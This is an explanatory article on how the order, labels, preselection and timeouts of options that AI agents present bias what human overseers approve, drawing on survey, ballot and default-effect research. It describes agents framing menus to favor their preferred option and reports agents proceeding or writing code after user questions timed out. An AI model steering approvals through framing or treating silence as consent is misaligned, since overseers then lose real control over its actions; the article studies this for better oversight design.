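# How the format of the options an AI presents biases what its human overseers approve

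## What does it mean to oversee an AI by choosing from a menu?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or changing database records. Most agents stop at certain points and wait for the overseer, the person whose approval the system needs before it acts. Overseers usually choose from a menu rather than answer an open question such as "what should happen now?" A menu here means the options an agent shows at one decision, together with their order, their labels and any preselected option.

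Survey researchers have known for more than half a century that the way a question lists its answers can change the answers people give. This matters for AI oversight because human approval is supposed to be a check on the agent, but an agent that writes the question and its options can influence what the human approves.

One invented case will serve throughout. A company is moving its customer records into a new database layout, a job programmers call a migration, and an agent runs part of it every night. One night the run fails because some old records break a rule that the new layout enforces. The agent reports this to the employee on call and offers four ways to go on:

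- A: roll back
- B: retry with checks off
- C: patch the data and continue
- D: pause and call an engineer

Rolling back restores the database as it was that evening and discards the night's work. Retrying with checks off will probably finish the job, but it lets the faulty records into the new database, where they may cause trouble weeks later. Patching means the agent edits the faulty records until they pass, which is fine if it guesses the right values. Calling an engineer wakes somebody up and leaves the database half moved until that person logs in. The best choice depends on facts that may not be on the menu, such as whether the backup works and how soon customers need the system.

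### Three ways of asking

The agent could present the same failure in other ways. It could ask a yes-or-no question, such as "Retry with checks off?" Or it could write an eleven-step plan, with switching off the checks as the sixth step, and ask the overseer to approve the whole plan at once. The database is in the same state each time. But an overseer who gets the yes-or-no question may never learn that rolling back was possible, and one who gets the plan may not notice the step that switches off the checks.

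Coding agents best illustrate all three forms because their makers publish how the requests work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the yes/no form for developers who build their own applications on Claude. When Claude wants to use a tool and no existing rule allows or forbids it, the application pauses and asks the user. Anthropic's sample program prints the request, waits for a "y" or an "n", and treats anything other than "y" as a refusal. Developers decide how many other options the overseer sees, and Anthropic lists six possible responses in all: approve, approve with changes, approve and remember (so that matching requests skip the prompt in future), reject, suggest an alternative, or send the agent an entirely new instruction.

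The step looks much the same in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In Microsoft's *Use tools with agents*, the user expands the details of a tool call, reviews its inputs, and then picks a one-time approval such as "Allow Once". Expanding the details is an extra action, so approving without reading them takes slightly less work.

Claude has a separate tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions when a decision has several reasonable answers. Each call contains one to four questions, with two to four options each. Claude writes the questions and options, and the developer displays them and returns the user's selection. Developers cannot add their own questions. Claude's options don't include an "Other" field, so Anthropic advises developers to display one after them and pass on whatever the user types there. Without that field, the format is purely closed, meaning that the overseer can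 answer only by choosing from the list.

Other toolmakers use nearly the same format. *Ask User Tool* describes the version in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Tzolov (2026), in *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)*, presented a Java copy of Claude's tool. *Feat: request user input tool*, a January 2026 code change by the developer Shijie Rao, set slightly tighter limits for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. LangChain, whose software many developers use to build agents, sets no numerical limits in its instructions to the model.

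| Tool | Questions per request | Options per question | Answering in one's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 1–4 | 2–4 | Developer must add "Other" |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 1–4 | 2–4 | A separate type of question |
| Codex, January 2026 (Rao) | 1–3 | 2–3, if any | Model decides whether to include "Other" |
| Spring AI (Tzolov) | One or more | 2–4 | Always possible |
| LangChain (LangChain) | One or more | No stated limit | "Other" always present |

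These numbers change quickly. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) reported that by September 2026 a test version of Codex accepted up to 32 options and added an editable "Other" entry to the list. In that version, pressing a digit immediately submits a listed option, while users have to type any answer that isn't listed.

The toolmakers also disagree about when the model should ask. Google's example of a yes/no question is whether to deploy an application now, a consequential decision to make with one keystroke. LangChain tells the model to go ahead on its best judgment rather than use the question tool for simple yes/no confirmations, although it lists confirming a plan as a proper use of the tool.

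Whole-plan approval has also become a standard feature. The plan agent that Microsoft added to VS Code in *October 2025 (version 1.106)* (2025) asks clarifying questions, then writes an implementation plan for the user to approve before it writes any code. GitHub (2026) brought a similar plan mode to its command-line agent, Copilot CLI. GitHub says that in the editor version of Copilot, the user reviews the finished plan and can click "Start Implementation" or open the plan in an editor to work through it. Nick Baumann co-wrote a change to Codex's planning instructions that called for the most compressed version, a checkpoint before the full plan with a summary of three to five bullet points and only one option, "Approve". Users who wanted to edit the summary had to pick "None of the above".

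Plans and menus overlap because the overseer's answers to early questions go into the plan. An overseer who picked "retry with checks off" from a short list at the start will later see it in the plan as a settled step, and is less likely to re-examine it than someone seeing it for the first time.

### Who arranges the menu

Several parties shape what the overseer sees. The toolmaker sets the limits, the model writes and orders the options, and the application developer decides how they look on the screen and could reorder them before anyone sees them.

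In the Codex change, Rao had the model put its recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to the end of its label. At least one other open-source agent gives its model the same instruction. A recommended option is one the AI marks as its preference. It may or may not also be the default, which is the option that takes effect if the overseer does nothing or only confirms. The Codex planning instructions in *plan prompt* made it the default by having the model proceed with the recommended option when a question went unanswered. Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) introduced an experimental question tool in VS Code with recommended answers "highlighted for quick decisions".

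The model also has considerable control over the wording. *Structured Input Showdown* (Liao, 2026) describes a small test in which three coding agents had to ask the user twelve questions, with the questions and options written in advance. Claude Code shortened the long descriptions to fit its screen, and Codex often cut them down to keywords. This was one developer's uncontrolled trial with a game-character questionnaire, but it shows that a developer who writes a careful warning next to "retry with checks off" cannot count on the overseer reading it.

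This is all normal in interface design. Apple's guidelines for apps that use machine learning, reproduced in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025), recommend listing the most likely option first and, where it makes sense in the app, selecting it by default, so that people can reach their goal without reading every option. Microsoft's *Radio group Preview*, a guide to the round buttons that let a user pick one item from a list, goes further and advises designers to routinely preselect an option, place it first, and make it the most logical response. Other guidance for web forms forbids preselection, on the grounds that people then miss the question or submit a wrong answer.

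Apple's and Microsoft's advice makes sense for choices like picking one of three suggested replies on a phone or setting how often to check for updates, where people gain little from reading the whole list. But an overseer approving an AI's action is there to read the options. One who picks "retry with checks off" without looking at the other three saves perhaps twenty seconds and skips the check the company is paying for.

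Apple also suggests ordering results so that the order implies how confident the system is. Where designers follow that advice, a person who picks the top item may be making sensible use of that information, so the choice alone doesn't show whether they were careless.

### The format effect

To say anything firmer one needs a definition. The format effect is the change in how often people approve an action when only its presentation changes:

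format effect = P(action approved | format 1) − P(action approved | format 2)

P stands for probability, and the bar means "given". The failure, the four actions, and the facts about each action stay the same across formats. Formats can differ in the order of the options, whether one is labeled "(Recommended)", whether one is preselected, or whether the action appears as a yes/no question or as one item in a list. When only the action's position changes, the format effect is called an order effect.

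The standard way to measure a format effect is a split-ballot experiment, in which researchers write two versions of a question, assign each person one at random, and compare the answers. Suppose the company collects 1,000 failures like the one above, all with the same four options, and randomly selects 500 in which to list "retry with checks off" first. In the other 500, it is listed third. If overseers approve it 210 times when it is first (42%) and 150 times when it is third (30%), the estimated format effect is 12 percentage points, which means that, on balance, about 60 of the 210 approvals were due to the option's position.

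The random draw is needed to tell whether overseers choose an option for its position, its label or its merit, because it breaks the link between merit and position. Without it, an agent might put its recommendation first, so that the first option also has the label and is quite possibly the best one. If a company's logs then showed that overseers pick the first option most of the time, any of the three could explain it.

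The measure has two limits. It describes only groups, because no single overseer sees both versions of the same failure fresh, so it can't identify which people would have chosen differently. It also doesn't show which version produced better decisions, since even a rate of 30% is too high if switching off the checks was a bad idea that night.

"Content held fixed" is also a hard condition to satisfy. Moving an option from third place to first changes nothing about the option, but adding "(Recommended)" tells the overseer what the agent thinks. *Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) reports that even the way a questionnaire divides hours or dollars into answer categories conveys information that may bias the replies. An overseer adds something only when the agent is wrong, and in those cases the label recommends the wrong option. Following the label is therefore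 a problem even if the agent is usually right and average accuracy doesn't suffer. A large format effect from a label means that approvals are tracking the agent's opinion, which the company already had without asking an overseer.

### Why presentation would matter at all

Survey methodology, the study of how to ask questions that get meaningful answers, has worked on these effects longer than any other field. Its best-known explanation is satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems acceptable instead of looking for the best one. Krosnick borrowed the word from Herbert Simon and introduced it to survey research in 1991.

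According to Krosnick and Presser, answering a question carefully takes four steps. A person has to interpret the question, search memory for relevant information, combine what comes to mind into a judgment, and translate that judgment into one of the available answers. Someone who does all four thoroughly is optimizing. In weak satisficing, a person goes through all four less carefully and gives the first answer that seems good enough. In strong satisficing, a person skips the two middle steps, reads the question superficially, and looks to its wording for a cue to an answer that is easy to choose and easy to defend afterwards. If there is no cue, they pick arbitrarily. Krosnick and Presser treat optimizing and strong satisficing as two ends of a scale, with most of the interesting behavior somewhere between.

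Both kinds have a counterpart on an approval screen. An employee who reads down the list and stops at the first option that sounds workable will favor the options near the top. An employee who does not want to think about databases at two in the morning will look for a cue. "(Recommended)" is a strong one, because choosing that option takes one key and is easy to defend the next day as what the system recommended.

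In Krosnick's theory, satisficing is more likely when the task is harder and when people have less ability or motivation. Difficulty includes how hard the question is to interpret, how fast the questions come and what else is going on in the room. Ability means skill at complex thinking, practice in thinking about the topic, and having a view ready beforehand. Motivation depends on whether people enjoy thinking, whether the topic matters to them, whether they believe their answers will have useful consequences, and how tired they are. Researchers infer satisficing from patterns in the answers, and other mechanisms can produce some of the same patterns, so the theory is best taken as an organized set of predictions.

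### How far an overseer resembles a survey respondent

The likeness is close in some respects. Both people answer a question that somebody else wrote, from a list that somebody else chose, usually while they would prefer to be doing something different. Krosnick and Presser observe that some respondents take part only because they have to, with no wish of their own to answer well. Overseers are often in that position, since the work stops until they reply. (Not always: in the Codex version that Vaughan describes, the agent carries on with other work while its questions wait, which should take off some of the pressure.)

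But a poll respondent who picks an answer at random loses nothing, whereas the employee with the failed migration may spend the next week repairing records. Real consequences ought to raise motivation and make format effects smaller. Expertise should also reduce these effects. Even before seeing the menu, a database engineer probably has a firm opinion about switching off checks, and so has little use for a cue. How much protection this gives depends on who is on call. Agents take on work so that people need not follow it closely, and the overseer may know less about tonight's failure than the agent does.

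Other differences could make the bias stronger for overseers than for survey respondents. A respondent can answer quickly from memory, but an overseer who wants to judge option C has to open the error log, find the faulty records and work out what the agent would change in them. The step that a satisficer skips therefore takes much more effort here than in an interview, and the temptation to skip it grows with the effort. A pollster also tries to write neutral answers and has no stake in which one wins, whereas the agent has a preferred option and, in some products, instructions to put it at the top.

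Repetition could make the effects of format larger or smaller. A survey ends after half an hour, while an overseer may answer the same kind of request many times a day for months. Practice raises ability, but fatigue lowers motivation, and so does a long run of requests that turned out to be harmless, because it teaches people that reading carefully makes no difference. The size of an effect in a telephone poll is therefore a poor guide to its size on an approval screen, even where the same mechanism causes both.

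## Does an option's place in the list change how often it is chosen?

In many experiments, an option's place in the list changes how often people choose it, usually by a few percentage points and occasionally by more than fifteen. Written lists mostly produce primacy effects, which favor options near the start, and spoken lists mostly produce recency effects, which favor options near the end. Both effects tend to be largest when people have little other basis for choosing.

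### Lists that people read

The 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, included a large test of order effects in written lists, which Krosnick and Alwin (1987) analyzed in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*. Interviewers handed people a card listing 13 qualities a child might have and asked which three were the most desirable. About two-thirds of the people saw the list in its usual order, and the rest saw it reversed. After excluding people with incomplete answers, the analysis covered 905 who saw the usual order and 446 who saw the reversed one. The table shows how often people put some of these qualities in their top three.

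| Quality | Usual place | Share choosing it | Reversed place | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Is responsible | 10 | 34.1% | 4 | 33.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

Good manners lost more than half its share when it moved from first to last on the list, and it fell from fifth to eleventh in the overall ranking. Honesty was the most popular option in both versions, but it also had the largest shift in the experiment, at 17 points. Responsibility, however, gained nothing when it moved up the list from tenth to fourth.

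Interviewers then asked for the three least important qualities, and the order of the qualities on the card made almost no difference to the answers. Krosnick and Alwin suggest that people knew the list better by then and had three fewer items to consider. If they are right, a menu's order should affect an overseer less on the second reading than on the first.

Krosnick and Alwin also expected order to have a stronger effect on people who found the task harder. They compared people who had at most a high school education and a low vocabulary score with people who had some college education and a high score. Order significantly changed how often the less educated group chose each of the six qualities at the two ends of the card, but it did so for only one of the six in the more educated group. Differences in sample size explain part of that gap, but for four of the six qualities the changes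 were also much larger in the less educated group.

Assignment to the experiment's two versions wasn't purely random, and people who saw the usual order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

An approval menu usually has two to four options instead of the card's thirteen, and a bad choice has consequences. Both differences should shrink the effect. However, an agent's options may all look acceptable, because the agent wrote each one as a sensible way to proceed. That would strengthen the effect, as it did on the card, where every quality was good and people could easily find three acceptable ones near the top.

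Krosnick and Alwin suggest several reasons why people reading a list favor the options at the top. The first options set the standard by which people judge the rest. People also think harder about early options, and because they mostly look for reasons to choose an option, the extra thought tends to help it. By the time they reach the later options, their minds are cluttered with thoughts about the earlier ones. And people who satisfice, taking the first acceptable option, may never seriously consider the end of the list.

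Eye-tracking studies, which record where people look on a screen, support the idea that later options get less attention. *Eye-Tracking Data* (Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2010) found that people answering a web survey looked longer at the first few options than at those further down. The same people were reluctant to read definitions one click away or to pay attention to initially hidden options. This suggests that overseers may overlook details in approval prompts like the one in VS Code, where they have to expand a tool call to see them.

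In *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, Höhne and Lenzner ran a similar experiment with 84 people and rating scales, which list answers in a natural order, such as "very satisfied" to "very dissatisfied". People didn't read all the answers, yet the order effects were small. The effects were larger when the scale ran down the page, as agents' menus usually do, than when it ran across.

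People may also treat an option's position as a sign of its quality. Smyth, Israel and colleagues (2019) describe rules of thumb that people apply to lists, such as that the top is good and that first means best, in *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings*. Search engines have probably strengthened that habit. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* describes a 2007 eye-tracking experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which college students trusted Google's ranking more than their own evaluation of the results.

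An overseer might take the first option in a menu to be the AI's recommendation, even if it isn't labeled as one. An overseer who stops reading early would choose better by reading on, but one who defers to the ranking may have already read every option.

### A model of reading from the top

A simple model shows how stopping early becomes a preference for the top of the list. Suppose an overseer reads a menu of n options from the top. Each option seems good enough with probability a, regardless of how the others seem, and the overseer takes the first one that passes. If none passes, the overseer picks one at random. The probability of choosing the option in place k is then:

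P(k) = a(1 − a)^(k−1) + (1 − a)^n / n

The first term is the chance that all the options above place k fail and the option in place k passes. The second term is the chance that every option fails and the random pick lands on place k.

With four equally good options, an overseer with no position bias would choose each one 25% of the time. The model gives these shares instead:

| Chance that an option passes | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place |
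|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.7 | 70.2% | 21.2% | 6.5% | 2.1% |
| a = 0.4 | 43.2% | 27.2% | 17.6% | 11.9% |
| a = 0.1 | 26.4% | 25.4% | 24.5% | 23.7% |

When the overseer has a 40% chance of accepting each option at first sight (a = 0.4), they pick the first option more than three times as often as the last, although neither is better. At a = 0.1, the gap is less than three percentage points, so reading carefully enough to rarely accept an option at first sight nearly removes the effect.

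The reason is easier to see from the gap between first and last place. If an option X moves from last place to first and the others keep their order, its share rises by:

P(X passes) × P(at least one other option passes)

If X is the only acceptable option, the overseer will find it wherever it is. If X isn't acceptable, the overseer picks it only when no other option is acceptable either, and then position doesn't matter. So position matters only when X and at least one other option are acceptable. With four options and a = 0.4, the gap is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 31 points, which matches the table.

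This also means that knowing which options are bad can protect an overseer from most, but not all, of the effect of order. In the failed database migration, suppose that rolling back is the right choice and retrying with checks off is a mistake. A hurried overseer finds all four options equally plausible, with a = 0.4 for each, and approves the retry 43% of the time if it is first and 12% if it is last. A better-informed overseer, who accepts rolling back with probability 0.9 and each of the other options with probability 0.05, approves the retry about 7% of the time if it is first and 3% if it is last.

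Longer lists widen the gap between first and last place even when overseers are strict. At a = 0.1, the gap grows from about 3 points on a list of four to about 7 points on a list of thirteen, because the overseer has more chances to accept an earlier option before reaching the last one.

These values of a are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. Real overseers sometimes go back and compare options. An overseer who found nothing acceptable would probably ask a question or call somebody before picking at random. The model can also produce a recency effect only if the overseer starts from the bottom of the list.

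### Ballots, where the choice counts

Elections are a good test of whether order still affects choices that have consequences, because some American states vary the order of candidates' names from place to place.

Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied 118 races in the 1992 elections in Ohio's three largest counties, where officials rotated the order of the names from precinct to precinct. Name order had a significant effect in 57 races (48%). Nearly all of these effects helped the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. The effects were stronger in races where the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties, where newspapers had given the race little coverage, and where no incumbent was running.

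Name order was rotated, not randomly assigned, so Miller and Krosnick checked whether the groups of precincts with different name orders were otherwise alike. Only two of their 159 comparisons of registration, votes cast and turnout showed a significant difference, fewer than expected by chance.

An advantage of two or three points is enough to decide a close race. According to Ohio State University's *Candidates Whose Names Are First On Ballot Receive Election Boost*, 3% of the Ohio races would have had a different result if officials had used a single name order, depending on which order they picked. Koppell and Steen (2004), in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, found that candidates in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary did better when listed first than in any other position in 71 of 79 contests. In seven of those, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin.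 MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, also found that candidates gained from being listed first.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, dispute how far this extends to well-known candidates. California draws the letters of the alphabet from a lottery container to set the order of names in one district, then rotates the order through the other 79. Ho and Imai used statewide elections from 1978 to 2002, with 473 candidates in 80 races. These were the average gains from being listed first, in percentage points:

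| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, Ho and Imai found no detectable effect of being listed first for either major party, although they could not rule out an effect of about one percentage point. Minor-party candidates typically gained between 0.2 and 0.6 points, which is large relative to their few votes. In primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates, nearly all candidates gained from being listed first. Ho and Imai estimate that name order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries.

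Ho and Imai's most useful criticism is of an earlier finding by Krosnick, Miller and Tichy that George W. Bush gained more than nine points in California in 2000 from being listed first instead of last. They showed that the districts where Bush was listed first had more registered Republicans. California had made only one random draw for the whole state, and the rotation from there happened to line up with where Republicans lived. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other places, the gain fell to about one point, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

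The two sides disagree less than this suggests. In Miller and Krosnick's own data from 1992, neither Bill Clinton nor George H. W. Bush gained detectably from his position on the ballot in any of the three counties. The two sides still disagree mostly about races such as those for the US Senate, where both major candidates did significantly better when listed first in one Ohio county but not in the other two.

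The list-reading model can account for this pattern. A committed Democrat voting in a general election finds only one acceptable candidate, wherever that name is on the ballot. In a Democratic primary, the same voter may find four candidates acceptable and choose the first one listed. Ho and Imai offer a similar explanation, in which voters keep reading only while considering another name seems worth the effort. This implies that order matters more when there are many candidates and little information about them.

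Knowing the system gives an overseer a basis for choosing, as a party label does for a voter. A database engineer who firmly opposes switching off checks is like a voter in a general election. An employee who has never heard of those checks is more like a voter choosing between two unfamiliar candidates for judge, and high stakes may not do much to reduce the effect of order on that employee's choice. Voters in Ohio knew that they were electing real officials, and name order still affected nearly half of the races.

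Miller and Krosnick also explain when a written list should favor late options. If people can think only of reasons against each candidate, they find the most objections to the first one, because they think hardest about it, and the last one benefits. This seems to be uncommon in elections, since Miller and Krosnick found only two significant recency effects in the Ohio races with two candidates. It could be more common on approval screens, because agents often ask for help after something has gone wrong. If all four ways of dealing with the failed migration look bad, the option at the top may attract the most criticism.

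### Lists that people hear

When someone reads a list aloud, listeners have little time to think about the first option before they hear the second. They have the most time to think about the last option, because the speaker then stops and waits for an answer. Memory also matters if the list is long. Krosnick and Alwin note that the first items are the most likely to enter long-term memory, while the last ones are still in short-term memory when the list ends. A long spoken list may therefore favor the options at both ends over those in the middle.

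Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues tested this in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (2007), using 548 experiments from 149 telephone surveys that the Gallup Organization ran between 1995 and 2000. Each experiment used a question with two possible answers, such as whether unemployment or crime was the more important problem. Interviewers read the answers in one order to a random half of the people and in the opposite order to the other half. Holbrook and colleagues then subtracted the share who chose an answer when it was read first from the share who chose it when it was read last.

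On average, an answer gained 2.19 percentage points from coming last. Of the 548 experiments, 19.2% found that people chose an answer significantly more often when it came last, and only 1.8% found that they chose it significantly more often when it came first. The other 79% showed no significant effect, but many may have been too small to detect one. The average experiment had 853 people, and with an evenly split question, a sample of that size needs a gap of nearly seven points to reach statistical significance. A real effect of two points would usually go undetected in a single experiment and become clear only when researchers combine hundreds of them.

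The recency effect also varied a lot around this average. It was stronger for questions with more sentences, longer sentences and longer words, and about 1.9 points stronger when the answers were whole sentences than when they were single words. The effect averaged 2.89 points among people who hadn't finished high school, compared with 0.57 points among people with at least some college education. Difficult wording made a large difference to less educated people and hardly any to those who had been to college.

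Recency also grew stronger by about 0.03 points with each earlier question, or roughly two points over an interview of 70 or 80 questions. In the 285 experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions, however, the number of questions had no detectable influence. Gallup randomized the order of the answers but not the difficulty of the questions or their place in the interview, so these comparisons could partly reflect other differences between the questions. Still, they fit the idea that tired people take shortcuts, and an overseer can easily get more than 20 requests in a day.

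Recency also depended on the wording before the list. It was strongest when the question began with a phrase like "Which of the following", which cues people to wait for all the answers. It was about 1.5 points weaker when the question sounded complete before any answers came, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Holbrook and colleagues think some people start forming an answer during the short pause after the opening question.

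They caution that this may not mean people answered more carefully. Some may have favored the first answer and others the last, so that the two biases canceled out. The same could be true of any average order effect near zero.

If these results extend to voice assistants, reading a menu aloud could reverse the bias it has on a screen. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used human interviewers and only two answers. Suppose the migration agent always puts its preferred option first. On a screen, that position would probably help the option. If a voice assistant read the same menu aloud, "pause and call an engineer" would have the advantage because it comes last.

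Four spoken options, each a full sentence about database checks, are also harder to follow than "unemployment or crime", so the effect could well be larger than two points. Interruptions complicate the prediction. In the 71 recorded interviews that Holbrook and colleagues analyzed to measure the pauses, nobody answered before hearing all the choices, but people may be less polite to a machine. An overseer who says "yes, do that" after the first option would show primacy, as would a reader who stops at the top of the page.

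### Small effects, null results and tests with AI

Order effects are far from universal. Krosnick and Alwin acknowledged in 1987 that many earlier experiments had found none. For rating scales, Smyth and colleagues list many studies in which order mattered for some or all of the questions, and six in which it made no significant difference. In the studies with usable figures, which covered 150 questions, reversing the scale moved the average answer by 3% to 17% of the scale's length.

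Smyth and colleagues varied the order of the answers to eight satisfaction questions in mail and web surveys. Order had a small but significant effect on all eight. People chose each end of the scale, "very satisfied" or "very dissatisfied", more often when it came first. Some approval prompts also have a natural order, from "always allow" through "allow once" to "deny", so it is plausible that people choose whichever end comes first slightly more often there too.

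Few experiments seem to have randomized the order of AI suggestions and counted how often people chose each position. The closest recent studies have mixed results, and none involved people approving an agent's action.

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, had 348 people browse catalogs of 150 movies, books or podcasts and pick 10 to 15 items from each, for a total of 12,097 choices. Some people saw the items in random order, others in an order ChatGPT chose for general appeal, and others in an order it personalized using a summary of their past chats. The order made no significant difference to how diverse people's choices were. It also had little effect on how far they strayed from popular titles. The only significant difference was that people who saw the personalized order strayed slightly less than people who saw a random one (p = 0.030).

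This is evidence against a strong order effect. If people had simply taken what came first, the order based on general appeal should have pushed them toward popular titles, and Matz and colleagues found no significant shift of that kind. But their measures describe the whole set of items a person chose, not how often people picked from the front of a row. People could have favored early items without changing the overall mix much. The task also made the order easy to resist, since people could browse freely, change their minds, and rely on their own taste in movies.

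By contrast, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that people showed a stronger position bias than AI agents did when the researchers randomized the order of a list.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people picked the first option 20.9% of the time across 1,618 responses to multiple-choice questions with answers in random order. That is less than the 25% expected by chance, whereas a primacy effect would push the figure above 25%. On a separate set of difficult science questions, people picked the first option 38.2% of the time. The paper interprets the difference as a sign of position bias, but the correct answer to every science question was in first place. People who knew the answer would have picked the first option anyway, so the higher figure can't show that position influenced them.

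## What does a preselected or recommended option do?

Agents often favor one menu option in several ways at once. In the failed database migration, the agent might list "retry with checks off" first, add "(Recommended)" to its label, place the cursor on it so that pressing Enter approves it, and go ahead with it if nobody replies. These features do different things.

If an option is only recommended, the overseer still has to choose. A preselected option is already selected when the menu appears, so accepting it takes one keystroke and picking another takes at least two. With a timeout, an option takes effect if the overseer does nothing. Preselection and timeouts both set a default, but an approval by timeout may mean that nobody saw the question, and a log that records only "retry approved" doesn't show which kind of approval it was.

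### What happens when nobody answers

In its early 2026 planning instructions, OpenAI had Codex go ahead with the recommended option when a question went unanswered and, as a safeguard, record the choice as an assumption.

The rule applied to questions about preferences and tradeoffs, such as whether to ship quickly or build something easier to maintain. OpenAI wanted the model to look up facts about the code for itself and to ask the user about things it couldn't discover by searching files. So when a user skipped a question, the model substituted its own guess for an answer that only the user could give.

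One of OpenAI's sample questions was whether to enable a database migration in the current release. The options were "Yes (Recommended)" and "No", so a user who skipped the question would get a plan that included the migration. In this mode the model could plan a migration but not run one, so the user could still catch the assumption later. That protection depends on the user reading the assumptions in the finished plan more carefully than they read the question.

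*Agent IDE* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's Codex code, also includes a January 2026 change to the question screen meant to prevent "silent auto-selection" of an answer. In another change, Charley Cunningham added a confirmation step for users who tried to submit with questions unanswered, which made skipping a question more deliberate, at least for someone at the screen.

A timer can let an AI proceed without any response from the user. Mercer (2026), in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?*, explained how to stop Codex from answering its own planning questions after 60 seconds. According to Mercer, the model could attach an optional time limit to a question, and at the end of July 2026 users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn this off.

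Anthropic tried something similar that month and soon reversed it. According to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), a July 1 release of Claude Code stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds and showed the countdown only for the last 20. If someone walked away after answering only some of a set of questions, the program submitted those answers and the model guessed the rest. Requests for tool permission or plan approval had no timer. But for users who had turned off permission prompts or approved whole classes of commands in advance, the questions were the only remaining check.

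Thariq, the Anthropic developer responsible for the question tool, explained on the forum Hacker News that users had complained about questions blocking long jobs. Thariq hadn't designed the tool as a safety gate but acknowledged that some users relied on it as one. Thariq also said the timer should have been optional from the start. Anthropic then changed the program so questions wait for an answer unless the user opts into a timeout.

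Accounts differ on what that timeout does. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, wrote that Claude Code adopts whichever option is selected when time runs out. In nocode.tech's account of the July 1 release, the program sent the model a message saying that the user might be away and that it should use its best judgment. If the program adopts the selected option, an overseer who glanced at the menu knows what will happen, whereas a model using its own judgment could pick any option or something that was never on the menu.

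Whether it is safer to treat silence as a refusal depends on what the agent asked. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*, requests to switch modes expire after 15 seconds in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. If the user misses the request because they are looking at another window, Cursor tells the agent that the user rejected the switch. When the request was to switch into planning mode, this automatic rejection removes a precaution. In another thread, *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a user reported that the agent went on to write code after its questions expired, and someone replied that this was a known issue.

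The remaining possibility is to wait. According to Anthropic, applications that developers build on Claude can leave a question open indefinitely, with the agent paused until someone answers. In the migration example, that could leave customers without a working database in the morning. Waiting delays the work, but nobody can later mistake it for approval. Under European data protection law, silence or a pre-ticked box likewise does not count as consent.

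### Why people keep the default

When the overseer is present, a timeout can't explain why they keep the default. Researchers usually give three explanations: effort, implied advice and the reference point.

The simplest explanation is effort. Keeping the default takes less work than changing it, including less mental work, because a person who accepts the default doesn't have to compare it with anything. Under the implied-advice explanation, people assume that whoever set the default thought it was the best choice. Under the reference-point explanation, people treat the default as something they already have. They then judge the other options by what they would lose and gain by switching, and losses usually weigh more than gains of the same size.

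These explanations predict different results for the migration menu. If preselection works by saving keystrokes, its effect should disappear when every option is equally easy to choose. If it works by implying advice, the effect should disappear when overseers know that the option was preselected at random. If it works by setting a reference point, the effect could remain after both changes.

The best-known experiment on defaults shows that the keystrokes needed to change a default can't fully explain its effect. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. Some read that the default was not to be a donor, others read that the default was to be one, and both groups could change it. The rest had to choose with no default.

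| Version | Share agreeing to be donors |
|---|---|
| Not a donor by default | 42% |
| Donor by default | 82% |
| No default | 79% |

Changing the default shifted consent by 40 percentage points, even though people could switch with one click. If the three groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the 40-point difference is roughly 17 points either way, so the effect was large but its exact size is uncertain.

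The version without a default shows which default changed more people's choices. People chose to donate about as often with no default as when donation was the default, so most of the gap between the two defaults came from willing donors who stayed with "not a donor", not from reluctant people who accepted the donor default.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. About 12% of people in Germany, where donors had to sign up, were registered as consenting, compared with more than 99% in Austria, where people had to opt out. Such countries differ in many other ways, and registered consent doesn't always lead to a donation. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out policies increased actual donations by about 16%, far less than the difference in consent.

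There is good evidence that people read defaults as advice. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found that people who favored organ donation were more likely to make it the default when asked to imagine setting the policy. Other people who were shown only the default drew conclusions about what the policymakers believed. Those conclusions were reasonable, because defaults often reveal what the person who set them thinks.

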